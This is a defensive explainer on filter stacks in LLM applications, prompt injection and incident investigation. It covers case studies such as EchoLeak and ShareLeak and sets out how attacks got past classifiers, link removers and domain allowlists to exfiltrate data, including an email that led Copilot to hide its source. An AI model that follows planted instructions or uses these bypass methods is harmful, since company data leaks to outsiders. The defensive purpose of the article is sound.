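# Runtime Monitoring and Incident Investigation for LLM Applications: How an Attack Got Past the Filters

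## The parts of a filtered LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM application is ordinary software built around an LLM and connected to something useful, such as a mailbox, a company's documents or a web browser. Those connections create a security problem because strangers can write to a mailbox or a web page, and the model may follow instructions they leave there. Developers therefore add filters. A filter, which many vendors call a guardrail, is a check outside the model's training that inspects a text or an action and can allow, change or block it. The filter stack is the series of filters and restrictions that a request goes through, from the user's input to the final effect.

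Some attacks get past the filters. Microsoft (2025), which sells such filters, concedes that attacks may evade them and aims to design its products so that a successful attack does not harm customers. When an attack does cause harm, someone has to explain how it happened, and they first need to know which parts the application has and in what order they act.

### The route of a request

Suppose an employee opens an email assistant in a browser and asks it to summarise recent messages about the second-quarter budget. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) opened a similar simulated assistant to public attack. The 839 contestants tried to make it send an unauthorised message, and they could attack it only by sending it an email.

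The employee's sentence is the user message. The application adds a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the model is for and what it must not do. A search component, the retriever, then searches the mailbox for relevant emails. In two of the contest's four levels, it returned the ten best matches. The application joins the system prompt, user message and emails into one long text, the assembled context, and passes it to the model.

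Joining the inputs creates a vulnerability because it can put an attacker's email in the same stream of text as the developer's rules. The model has no certain way to treat the rules as commands and the email only as data.

The model can output an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the application to run a function, such as sending an email with a given address and body. The application's code executes the call, so the developer can add a check before it runs. The result often goes back into the context and the model runs again. A single user request may repeat this loop several times, and each round can bring in new text from outside.

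Last, the browser displays the answer, and this step can leak private information. If the answer contains an image reference, the browser fetches the image from whatever server the address names, and the address can carry data. In the attack Microsoft describes, hostile text causes the model to find something private and write it into an image address on the attacker's server. After the model has finished, the browser sends that information to the attacker when it requests the image, without anyone clicking.

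### Where the filters sit

The first filter is usually an input classifier, a model that scores text before the main model receives it. Microsoft trained one such classifier, Prompt Shields, on known attack techniques in several languages. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that check the emails and files its Gemini assistant retrieves. The application drops any items that contain hostile instructions and answers from the rest, or blocks the whole response if every item contains them. A classifier that checks only the user message never receives the hostile email, because the email enters the context later.

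A filter can also be an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to flag attacks. Another option is TaskTracker, a research tool from Microsoft that compares the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) before and after the model processes outside text, and flags a shift that suggests the model has taken up a new task. TaskTracker uses the model's internals, but it still counts as a filter because it returns a verdict and isn't part of the model's training.

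The next part is the model, which has a defence of its own that people easily mistake for a filter. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and to ignore commands that appear inside documents. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) credits this training with stopping most of the known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations. Unlike a filter, the training adds no separate component and produces no score or verdict; the model either complies or does not. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise distinguishes "model hardening" from the guardrails around the model. The distinction matters to an investigator because a filter can log its decision, while a model that ignored a hostile instruction may leave only a normal-looking answer.

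Spotlighting also falls outside the definition, because it changes all outside text without inspecting any of it. The application wraps the text in random delimiters, inserts a marker between words, or encodes all of it, and uses the system prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.

When the model requests a tool call, a tool permission check compares the request with a policy that sets which tools this assistant may use, for whom, and after which other calls. Gavish describes a central policy engine at Google that holds such rules. Staff can change them by editing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a classifier. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends granting an agent few privileges at first and withdrawing each one after use. Some checks leave the decision to a person. Gemini may ask for confirmation before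 it deletes a calendar event, and Copilot in Outlook writes a draft that the user has to send.

An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Google's filter blocks external images and replaces suspicious links with a short notice.

Finally, egress control restricts where data may go. The simplest form is a list of permitted web domains. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that such a list is weak because many respectable sites redirect visitors, so a link can begin on a permitted domain and end on the attacker's server. OpenAI instead checks the exact address. Its agent may fetch it automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found it on the public web. The crawler is unlikely to have found an address that contains a user's private data. If the crawler has no record of an address,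 the agent must try another site or the user gets a warning.

Microsoft sorts defences into probabilistic ones, such as classifiers, judges and spotlighting, which lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack by design. A ban on external images is deterministic, but its guarantee doesn't cover links that the user clicks.

### Score, threshold, verdict

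A classifier gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for texts that look more like attacks. The developer chooses a threshold, and the verdict depends on whether the score is above it. Enforcement means acting on the verdict, for example by dropping the email or stopping a tool call. Prompt Shields reports a detection but leaves the blocking to the application, so a correctly detected attack still gets through if the application ignores the report.

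The scores in this table are invented, and the threshold is 0.80.

| Email | Truth | Score | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly newsletter | Harmless | 0.03 | Allow | Correct |
| Manager asks for a contract to go to a supplier today | Harmless | 0.86 | Block | False positive |
| Open command to the assistant | Attack | 0.97 | Block | Correct |
| Attack worded as a colleague's reminder | Attack | 0.41 | Allow | Miss |

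A false positive is a harmless text that the filter flags. A miss, or false negative, is an attack that the filter inspects and judges harmless. Raising the threshold can reduce false positives but cause more misses, and lowering it can do the reverse. At 0.40 the classifier would catch the disguised attack but still block the contract, while at 0.90 it would release the contract but still miss the attack. No threshold classifies all four emails correctly, because one harmless email scores higher than one of the hostile ones.

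Real mail routinely produces this overlap, since colleagues write instructions to each other. Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned their classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test texts. At a rate of 5%, an assistant that handles 10,000 harmless emails a day would block 500 of them. For a later test, they raised their text classifier's threshold to 0.99. It then flagged none of the harmless synthetic emails but missed many attacks. They measured its recall, the share of attacks it flagged, on 25,323 contest emails that had induced the assistant to call its email tool. The original version had a recall of 60%, missing about 10,000 emails, and an update reached 68%. An LLM judge reached 99.4% on the same emails but cost much more to run. Four detectors together reached 99.8%, counting an email as caught if any of them flagged it.

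OpenAI is more sceptical of input classifiers. It argues that they usually miss fully developed attacks because detecting a manipulative message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The contest figures are more consistent with this view than they appear, because recall is measured per attempt and an attacker can keep trying. Teams that eventually beat the LLM judge needed 506 submissions on average before their first success, compared with 89 for the text classifier. Recall also depends on who is attacking. In the contest's second phase, which had stronger defences, recall on contestants' emails fell to 49% for the updated classifier and 96.5% for the judge.

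An attack that evades the detectors can still fail. In the first phase, about 180,000 submissions reached the model undetected, but the model called the email tool in only 7,200 of those cases, and used the right recipient and content in only 3,000. The organisers also recorded how the model responded to emails that the detectors had flagged, and it called the tool far more often for these, in 34,000 of 183,000 cases. Wording that evades a detector seems to be less effective at making the model call the tool.

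### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in content that the application will read for someone else, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. That user is the victim and may be unable to see the text, for instance if it is white on a white background. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid.

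People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained in a blog post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted input, while jailbreaking attacks the safety measures inside the model and doesn't require that combination. Usage still varies, however. The vendor Pillar Security points out that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks for LLM applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, on the reasoning that both work through crafted input. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by the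 Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking as separate incident types.

The narrower usage is better for an investigation because it distinguishes the attacker from the victim. If an employee talks the assistant into writing something its rules forbid, that is a jailbreak, and the employee is the attacker. If an outsider's email causes the assistant to send a budget figure to a stranger, the log also shows an employee's account, but suspending that account would punish the victim. An outsider's email may also use a jailbreak technique to get the model to drop its trained rules. This is still an indirect injection, because the attack came in through the email.

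### Filtering, monitoring, investigation and red teaming

Suppose the hostile budget email arrives on a Monday. The input classifier, which filters requests while they are still running, gives it a score of 0.41 and lets it through. Overnight, a monitoring system that watches activity across many requests detects that the assistant has written to an address no employee has ever used. It raises an alert, but the alert doesn't block anything by itself. On Tuesday an analyst investigates by collecting the records and working out how the message was sent. A month earlier, the company might have paid a red team to attack the assistant and find the weakness first. Gavish describes two kinds of red teaming at Google, one with human specialists who work from realistic user profiles and one with software that generates and varies attacks at scale.

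One product can serve two of these purposes. Prompt Shields returns a verdict that the application can act on, and its detections also appear as alerts in the portal that a company's security staff monitor. The purposes still need different evidence. A red team has to show that an attack can work, while an investigator has to show that one worked on a particular day against particular people.

General security practice separates monitoring and investigation in the same way. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, known as NIST SP 800-61r3. It describes monitoring as the search for potentially adverse events, and incident analysis as the work of establishing what happened, how and why. An event is any observable occurrence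 on a computer system. An incident is an event that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems, or that violates or threatens to violate security policy. A hostile email that the classifier missed and the model ignored is an event, but whether it is also an incident depends on how close the analyst thinks it came to succeeding.

Such judgements, and the quality of the monitoring behind them, also affect the public record. In August 2026 OWASP ranked prompt injection the top risk for LLM applications for the third time in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Few attacks may have succeeded, or few may have been noticed, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

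CoSAI suggests that investigators ask whether an attacker bypassed any of the guardrails. That is a fair opening question, but if the answer is yes, the analyst still has to establish which figure went to which address, and when. The analyst then looks for the injection point, the log entry at which the hostile text first entered the model's context. From there the analyst can list the filters that inspected the text and investigate why each let it pass, since the reasons may well differ. Someone also has to work out what the company should change and who was affected, because the same email may be in forty other mailboxes. Part of the evidence may belong to another firm. CoSAI makes model suppliers responsible for safety training and standard guardrails, and the companies that build and run applications responsible for context, application-level filtering and incident detection. An analyst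 at one of those companies may have to ask the model supplier why a built-in guardrail did not trigger.

### The incident cycle

Investigation is one part of incident response. In CoSAI's five-phase version, a team prepares by listing its models, assigning roles and arranging for logs; detects and analyses the incident; contains the damage, for instance by disabling the assistant's tools; removes the cause and recovers; and reviews the case afterwards to learn from it. NIST used to describe a similar cycle with four phases. Nelson and colleagues replaced it with six functions, of which Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. They did so because the old cycle suited a time when incidents were rare and over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so teams should often pass on a lesson as soon as they have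 it, without waiting for a final review.

The phases can conflict. CoSAI recommends containing an attack on an assistant that remembers past conversations by resetting its memory. That memory may hold the only surviving copy of the hostile text, so CoSAI tells responders to take forensic copies first. Nelson and colleagues describe the same conflict between restoring service quickly and investigating thoroughly, and they leave each organisation to decide how to balance the two.

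## How a filter stack fails

CoSAI's opening question is whether an attacker bypassed any of the guardrails. A company that answers yes still knows little about what to repair, because "bypassed" covers six different events. For example, retraining a filter would not help if it never ran on the route the attack took, or if it gave a correct warning and the application continued anyway.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) also argues for more specific terms. It compares prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a software flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Engineers gave a separate name to overflows in one region of memory, the stack, which helped them develop a defence specific to that region. Ravia would classify prompt injections by the attacker's technique, but the categories below are based on what the filter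 did, because an investigator can check that against the filter's records.

### Six kinds of failure

| Kind | What happened | Evidence that identifies it | Repair it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered route | The filter never ran on the route the attack took | Other steps of the request have log entries, but this filter has none | Run the filter on that route |
| Mismatched text | The filter inspected a different text from the one the model or browser acted on | The filter's stored input differs from what the model or browser received | Inspect the final form of the text |
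| Miss | The filter inspected the hostile text and scored it below the threshold | An entry with the hostile text, a low score and the verdict "allow" | Retrain the classifier, move the threshold, or add a control that doesn't depend on recognising the text |
| Unenforced verdict | The filter flagged the text and nothing stopped | A "flagged" verdict and a completed tool call in the same request | Make the action wait for the verdict and obey it |
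| Misplaced trust | A rule trusted a source or destination that the attacker could use | An "allow" decision that rests on a list entry or an exemption | Narrow or remove the exemption |
| Split attack | Each message was harmless and only the sequence did harm | Reviewers agree with every single verdict but object to the whole | Judge the sequence |

The final action of an attack rarely shows how the filters failed. An email to a stranger looks the same in the outbox in every case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the same point about how an agent comes under an attacker's control. A poisoned memory, a malicious plugin and a fresh injection can all produce the same tool calls, but they require different evidence and repairs.

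An uncovered route is hard to prove because a missing log entry can mean either that the filter didn't run or that it ran and logged nothing. An investigator can often find out which by sending a harmless marked text along the same route and checking whether the filter logs it. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) gives an example of an uncovered route from Capsule Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents. A guardrail restricted which files a coding agent could open, but the agent reached the same data by another path. A filter can also cover a route only some of the time. In the Reprompt attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the safeguards against data leaks applied only to the initial request, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft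 Copilot* (2026).

A length limit can cause the classifier and the model to receive different text. Suppose the email assistant sends the classifier only the first page of each message but gives the model the whole message. A hostile sentence on page two then reaches the model, and the log shows that the classifier ran and returned "allow". This looks like a miss until someone compares the classifier's input with the model's. Reports from August 2026 describe another variant, in which the hostile instructions were unreadable when they were scanned. Retraining the classifier doesn't help in these cases, because it may well have been right about the text it received.

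For a true miss, the gap between the score and the threshold matters. With the threshold at 0.80, a score of 0.78 would suggest a small adjustment. The disguised budget email scored 0.41, and a threshold low enough to catch it would block ordinary mail too. A score of 0.02 would suggest that the classifier had learned nothing about this type of attack. The investigator needs the threshold and classifier version in use on the day of the attack, because either may have changed since.

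ForcedLeak, an attack that the security firm Noma demonstrated against Salesforce's Agentforce platform, exploited misplaced trust in a list of permitted domains. An outsider put instructions in a public sales enquiry form, and an employee later asked the AI agent to process the enquiry. The agent followed the instructions and sent customer data to a domain on the list. That domain had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. The filter applied the list correctly, but nobody had checked who could control the domains on it.

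Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted addresses. Capsule then found PipeLeak, another attack on the same platform, which sent the data out by email using a tool the agent had permission to use. The list did not cover that route. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce called the email problem "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". His objection is fair when every operation needs approval, but weaker against a rule that requires approval only when the agent writes to an outside address for the first time.

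Split attacks are the only kind that can succeed even when every filter judges correctly. Capsule describes conversations in which an attacker spreads a request over several innocent-looking turns, and each turn passes inspection. Outgoing requests can be split too. The Hacker News mentions ZombieAgent, a variant of the ShadowLeak attack that sends data out one character at a time, so a check on any single request finds nothing confidential. To distinguish a split attack from a series of filter errors, an investigator can show each message to a reviewer who hasn't seen the others. If the reviewer would have allowed all of them, retraining on the separate messages would mostly teach the classifier to block harmless text.

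The fix is a filter that judges the conversation so far, or a policy that takes earlier tool calls into account. Even this can miss an attack split across conversations. In a hypothetical scenario that Matsuoka describes, someone plants a dormant rule in an agent's shared memory, and months later another person's routine-looking email activates it. A filter that reads either conversation in full still has only half of the attack. Researchers have demonstrated the scenario's parts, but Matsuoka found no public record of the complete sequence up to 5 August 2026.

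### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim found that an outsider could extract private data from it by sending an employee a single email. The attack worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question on a topic that led it to retrieve the email, even if they had never opened the email or clicked anything. Goldman (2025), in *Fortune*, called this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

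EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration. Ravia, who works on the team that found it, writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on the public accounts, Reddy and Gujral (2025) also report no evidence that real attackers used it.

The email first had to enter the model's context. The researchers made it long and covered many ordinary office topics so that Copilot's retriever would select it for many questions. The retriever, which isn't a filter, worked as intended. The attack then had to get past several controls, each of which relied on an assumption.

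The first filter was Microsoft's injection classifier, which relied on the assumption that an attack on an AI assistant looks different from a message to a person. The researchers wrote their email as instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI. Ravia concedes that detecting such an email is inherently difficult, and also blames a shortage of good examples of real attacks for training classifiers. This failure was probably a miss, meaning that the classifier inspected all of the text and gave it a low score. Confirming this would require Microsoft's logs, because the researchers could see only that their email got through.

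The next control removes links to outside sites from Copilot's answer before the user sees it. The hostile email contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address. To block this, the link remover had to recognise everything the chat window would display as a link. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images that has more than one way to write a link. The remover recognised the usual way but ignored a rarer one that the chat window accepted. This is a case of mismatched text, because the two programs interpreted the same characters differently.

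The researchers now had a working attack, but the employee still had to click the link. The click was in effect another control, which worked only if nothing could leave the page unless a person chose to send it. But browsers load images automatically. The link remover was also supposed to catch image addresses, but it had the same gap for those. The researchers replaced the link with an image, so the attack no longer needed a click.

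The one remaining control was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, which tells the browser which domains it may load images from. The list had about thirty entries, most of them Microsoft services, and did not include the attacker's server. The policy's designers had assumed that a request to a permitted domain would end there. The researchers searched the list for a service that would pass a request on. A SharePoint service did so, but only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses for anyone. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the private data in the address. This is a variant of the redirect problem that OpenAI sees in domain lists, except that here the trusted service made the onward request itself.

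Copilot also normally lists the documents it used for an answer, so an employee might have noticed a strange email among them. But the hostile email contained an instruction not to mention it, and the model complied. This safeguard depended on the model reporting its sources even when one of them contained instructions not to. An investigator who had only the text of the answer would therefore have found no reference to the email.

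A single repair would have stopped some versions of this attack but not others. If Teams had refused to fetch outside addresses, the image would have failed to load, but the version with a link would still have worked on anyone who clicked. If the link remover had recognised the rarer notation, both versions would have failed, at least until someone found another. Reddy and Gujral recommend limiting answers to a safe subset of Markdown, which is sturdier than deleting known dangerous forms because an unfamiliar notation then fails by default. They also recommend permitting only the application's own domains where possible, but that wouldn't have been enough by itself, since the Teams service belonged to Microsoft. Their comparison of defences against each step of the attack is theoretical, and they ran no experiments.

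Copilot let a stranger's email direct what it did with the company's internal data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and thinks it was the main fault, rather than a flaw in any of these controls. Reddy and Gujral note that the attack would fail by design if Copilot never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. But Copilot would then also ignore a new customer's email when an employee asked about that customer's order.

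According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had begun repairs by April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, and the researchers published in June. The underlying weakness seems to have persisted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers new attacks that the same team disclosed on 3 December 2026.

### ShareLeak

In ShareLeak, one control reportedly raised a warning, unlike in EchoLeak, where no warning has been reported. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, and companies can set up an agent to process entries from a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists. In November 2025, Capsule found that an outsider could take over such an agent through the comment field of a public form. Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's instructions, and the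 comment was written to look like one of them. In Capsule's test, the agent looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers and emailed them to an outside address through Outlook.

VentureBeat and CSO Online report that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during the test but did not stop the data from leaving. Both articles rely on Capsule's disclosure, so neither independently confirms it. Capsule also has a commercial interest in the story. Its product checks an agent's tool calls before they run, and it announced the product and $7 million in funding on the day it published the flaw. The flaw itself is not in doubt, since Microsoft accepted and fixed it, but Capsule is the only source for the detail about the warning.

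Neither article identifies the mechanism or gives the time of the warning, and the right repair depends on both. If the warning came before the email, the application had the verdict and sent the email anyway, perhaps because someone had set the filter to report and not to block. If it came after the email, the filter was right but too slow, and the application should have waited for it. The verdict may also have governed only the agent's written reply, so the application might have suppressed the reply and still sent the email. An investigator with access to the logs could distinguish these cases by comparing the times of the verdict and the tool call and checking which setting linked them.

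VentureBeat notes that Copilot Studio already lets an outside security service approve or block a tool call before it runs. That would close the gap if the service answers in time and the agent stops when it gets no answer. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that judging an agent's intent "cannot always work" and that observing what the agent does is more reliable. He is probably right for investigators, but observing an email after it was sent would have been no better a defence against ShareLeak than the original warning.

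Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December 2025 and fixed it on 15 January 2026, with no action needed from customers. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-21520, appeared a week later. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which reproduces the data from Microsoft's advisory, lists the status as "Not Exploited". VentureBeat still advised companies to search their records from 24 November, when Capsule found the flaw, to 15 January. The flaw presumably existed before Capsule found it, so a careful search would start earlier.

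The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, calls ShareLeak and PipeLeak incidents, although the known leaks took place in Capsule's tests. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases should check whether the leaks in an entry happened only in tests.

### When two kinds fit

In ShareLeak, the company's data loss prevention filter, which looks for confidential information in outgoing data, also failed to react to the email. According to VentureBeat, this was because the email left through an Outlook action that the system treated as authorised. That explanation fits two kinds of failure. The filter may never have received emails that an agent sent through that action, which would be an uncovered route. Or it may have received the email and let it pass because a rule exempted authorised actions, which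 would be misplaced trust.

An uncovered route and an exemption need different repairs. If the route was uncovered, someone has to connect the filter to the agent's email tool, and rewriting the filter's rules would change nothing. If an exemption let the email through, the filter is already connected and the rule has to change. The filter's log should show which one happened. An entry for that email with the verdict "allow" indicates an exemption. If that email has no entry but employees' own emails do, that indicates an uncovered route. Until someone has checked the log, the failure can only be classified as one of the two.

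Sometimes a failure can be classified in two ways, but the fix is the same. Varonis, a security firm, describes a later Copilot flaw in which the step that disarmed images ran on the finished answer, after the browser had already loaded an image from the unfinished one. This could be called mismatched text, because the browser acted on a draft that the filter hadn't inspected, or a verdict that came too late to enforce. In both cases, the developer should hold back the answer until the check is complete.

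Classifying each filter's failure separately is more useful than looking for one label for the whole incident. EchoLeak involved a probable miss, mismatched text and misplaced trust. If investigators had recorded only "prompt injection", they would have sent all the work to the team that trains the classifier.

### Shared blind spots

Developers stack filters so that one might catch what another misses. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, meaning that one filter missing an attack doesn't change the chance that the others miss it, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three.

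Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three filters for a common reason. Each filter still misses 10% of all attacks, so its other misses, also 5% of all attacks, come from the remaining 95%. Its miss rate on those is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. If these other misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three filters is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.01%. This is fifty times the 0.1% that would get through if all misses were independent, and nearly all of it is the 5% with a common cause.

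| Out of 10,000 attacks, how many get past | Independent misses | 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two filters | 100 | 526 |
| Three filters | 10 | 501 |
| Four filters | 1 | 500 |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a company that tests each filter alone can't tell which column describes its filters. With the shared blind spot, adding a fourth filter of the same sort stops about one more attack in 10,000. Even if only 0.1% of attacks defeated all three filters for a common reason, the share getting through would roughly double, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

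The email contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran allows a rough comparison with real detectors. If the LLM judge (0.6% missed) and the updated text classifier (32% missed) failed independently, together they would miss about 0.2%. All four detectors together also missed 0.2%, so either the other two added very little or some misses overlapped. The published percentages are too coarse to show which.

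Filters can miss the same attacks because they share training data or code. If good examples of real attacks are as scarce as Ravia says, two vendors' classifiers have probably learned from many of the same ones, and both may be less likely to flag an attack that doesn't address an AI. In EchoLeak, one gap in the link remover let through both links and images, so the protections against each were not independent. A domain list fails for different reasons than a classifier, so adding one to a classifier should help more than adding a second classifier.

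All these percentages describe a fixed collection of attacks, but an attacker doesn't draw from it at random. The EchoLeak researchers worked on controls of quite different designs, one at a time, until they had bypassed each. Once an attacker has found an email in the 5%, they can send it repeatedly, and nearly every copy will get through. They can also send it to other companies that use the same product. Matsuoka calls this correlated exposure and warns that it invalidates the usual assumption that failures are independent.

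To measure how much the filters' misses overlap, a team must run every filter on the same attacks and count how many get past all of them. Ordinary logs often can't provide that count. If the first block ends the request, the later filters never receive the text, so the logs don't show whether they would have caught it.

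## What a useful record contains

Two timestamps would show whether Microsoft's warning in ShareLeak came before or after the email went out. A few similar details can also distinguish most of the other failures from one another. The application has to save these details while it runs, because by the time anyone investigates, the attacker may have deleted the hostile document and the vendor may have replaced the classifier.

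### Logs, traces and spans

A log is a series of timed entries that a program writes as it runs. One request to the email assistant can produce dozens of entries on several machines, mixed in with entries from other people's requests. A trace is the linked record of everything done for one request. It consists of spans, each covering one timed step, such as a mailbox search or a tool call. Every span records the IDs of its trace and its parent, the larger step it belongs to, so software can draw the request as a tree.

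Engineers developed tracing to find slow or broken steps, so a performance record contains durations, error codes, model names and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). To serve as evidence, a record has to show someone who wasn't there what text each part of the application received and what it did with that text. A performance record of the budget email attack might show that the model read 6,200 tokens and answered in 2.7 seconds without an error. These values would look normal because the attack succeeded without breaking anything.

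Performance data can still be useful as evidence. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives a sample response to a blocked request, with all token counts at zero. An investigator could infer from those zeros that the main model never processed the text.

### The evidence, field by field

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Assembled context, exactly as the model received it | What text could have influenced the model? |
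| Text as each filter received it | Did the filter inspect what the model read? |
| Raw score | How close did the filter come to flagging the text? |
| Threshold at the time | Would a small adjustment have caught it? |
| Verdict | What did the filter decide? |
| Enforcement result | What did the application do about the verdict? |
| Filter and model versions | Which classifier and which model need testing? |
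| System prompt version | Which rules had the developer given the model? |
| Retrieved documents | Which outside text came in, and from where? |
| Tool arguments and results | What did the assistant do, and did it work? |
| Sampling settings | How much could chance have affected the output? |
| Identity | Whose permissions did the assistant use? |
| Session | Which earlier messages could have mattered? |
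| Time | In what order did things happen? |

The record has to contain the final text of the assembled context. If a team saves the system prompt and the emails separately and rejoins them for the investigation, it may not notice that the application had shortened one of the emails. The text the filter checked needs its own entry so that an investigator can see whether it matches the assembled context.

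A hash, a short string computed from a text, can make this comparison faster. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, so matching hashes show, for practical purposes, that two texts were identical. The application should hash each email before joining it to the others, because the hash of the whole context would not match the hash of one email. Investigators can't read a hostile instruction from a hash, so the text still has to be stored somewhere.

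Many logs reduce a filter's work to the word "allowed". These two invented records show what that leaves out.

| Field | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Allow | Allow |
| Score | 0.78 | None |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Characters inspected | 2,140 | 0 |
| Note | None | Classifier unreachable, default applied |

The classifier scored the first email within 0.02 of the threshold for flagging it. It never ran on the second email. The developer had set the application to continue when it got no verdict, and the application logged the result as "allow". A lower threshold or more training might fix the first failure, but fixing the second requires making the application retry or stop when the classifier is down. An investigator can't tell which repair is needed from a log with only the top row.

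A record needs separate fields for the filter's verdict and the action taken. AWS, for example, offers a "detect mode" in which its filters report what they find but take no action. The sample record in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* contains both `detected: true` and `action: NONE`. AWS recommends this mode for testing a filter before deployment. A filter left in it by mistake would produce the same record during a real attack.

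The identity recorded in a log can be misleading when an application uses one account for everyone. AWS can log each model call with the account or role that made it. If the email assistant makes all its calls under a single role, the log shows the assistant's role but not the employee who asked the question. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the only log field that comes from the caller is an optional set of labels, so the developer would have to put the employee's identifier there.

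### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for the data that software reports about its own operation. Its "semantic conventions" are agreed names for the fields. Shared names let an analyst search across products without having to know that one uses "model" where another uses "engine". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets names for model calls, document searches and tool calls, among other things.

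For a model call, the convention requires the kind of operation and the provider's name. It also calls for the conversation's identifier and the requested model where these are available, and recommends the token counts, the sampling settings and the model that actually answered. The requested and answering models have separate fields because a general name can stand for several versions. In the convention's examples, an application requests `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` responds. The sampling settings control how random the model's choice of words is. A higher temperature, for example, makes it more random. Another field records the seed, a starting number for the random choices. Reusing the seed when repeating a run makes the same answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

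OpenTelemetry tells developers of tracing software not to capture system prompts, messages, answers, tool arguments or tool results unless the user opts in. The reasons are storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and to users' data. With these defaults, a trace of the budget email attack would probably show that a tool called `send_email` ran, but not the recipient's address.

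A company that wants the text can attach it to the spans, which the convention describes as suitable for settings such as testing environments. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. Separate storage also suits investigations, because engineers can study timings without reading anyone's mail, while a smaller group has permission to open the text. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet standardized how to write the reference, so an analyst may need to learn each product's method.

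A trace may be incomplete even with content capture turned on. The convention lets software shorten messages and lets the application alter them before they reach the trace, for instance to remove names. For retrieved documents, it calls for only an identifier and a relevance score. If the attacker edits a shared document after the attack, an investigator who looks it up by its identifier will find a harmless text. The application should save a copy of what it retrieved, or at least a hash that would reveal the edit.

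The field names are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026 so they could develop at their own pace. The conventions there were labelled "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells software that produces such traces, and advises companies to treat their field names as a versioned interface and test them. Before the move, OpenTelemetry had said that existing tools should keep writing their older field names unless a user chose the new ones. An investigator who searches for a field's current name may therefore find nothing even though the data was recorded.

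### Spans for filters

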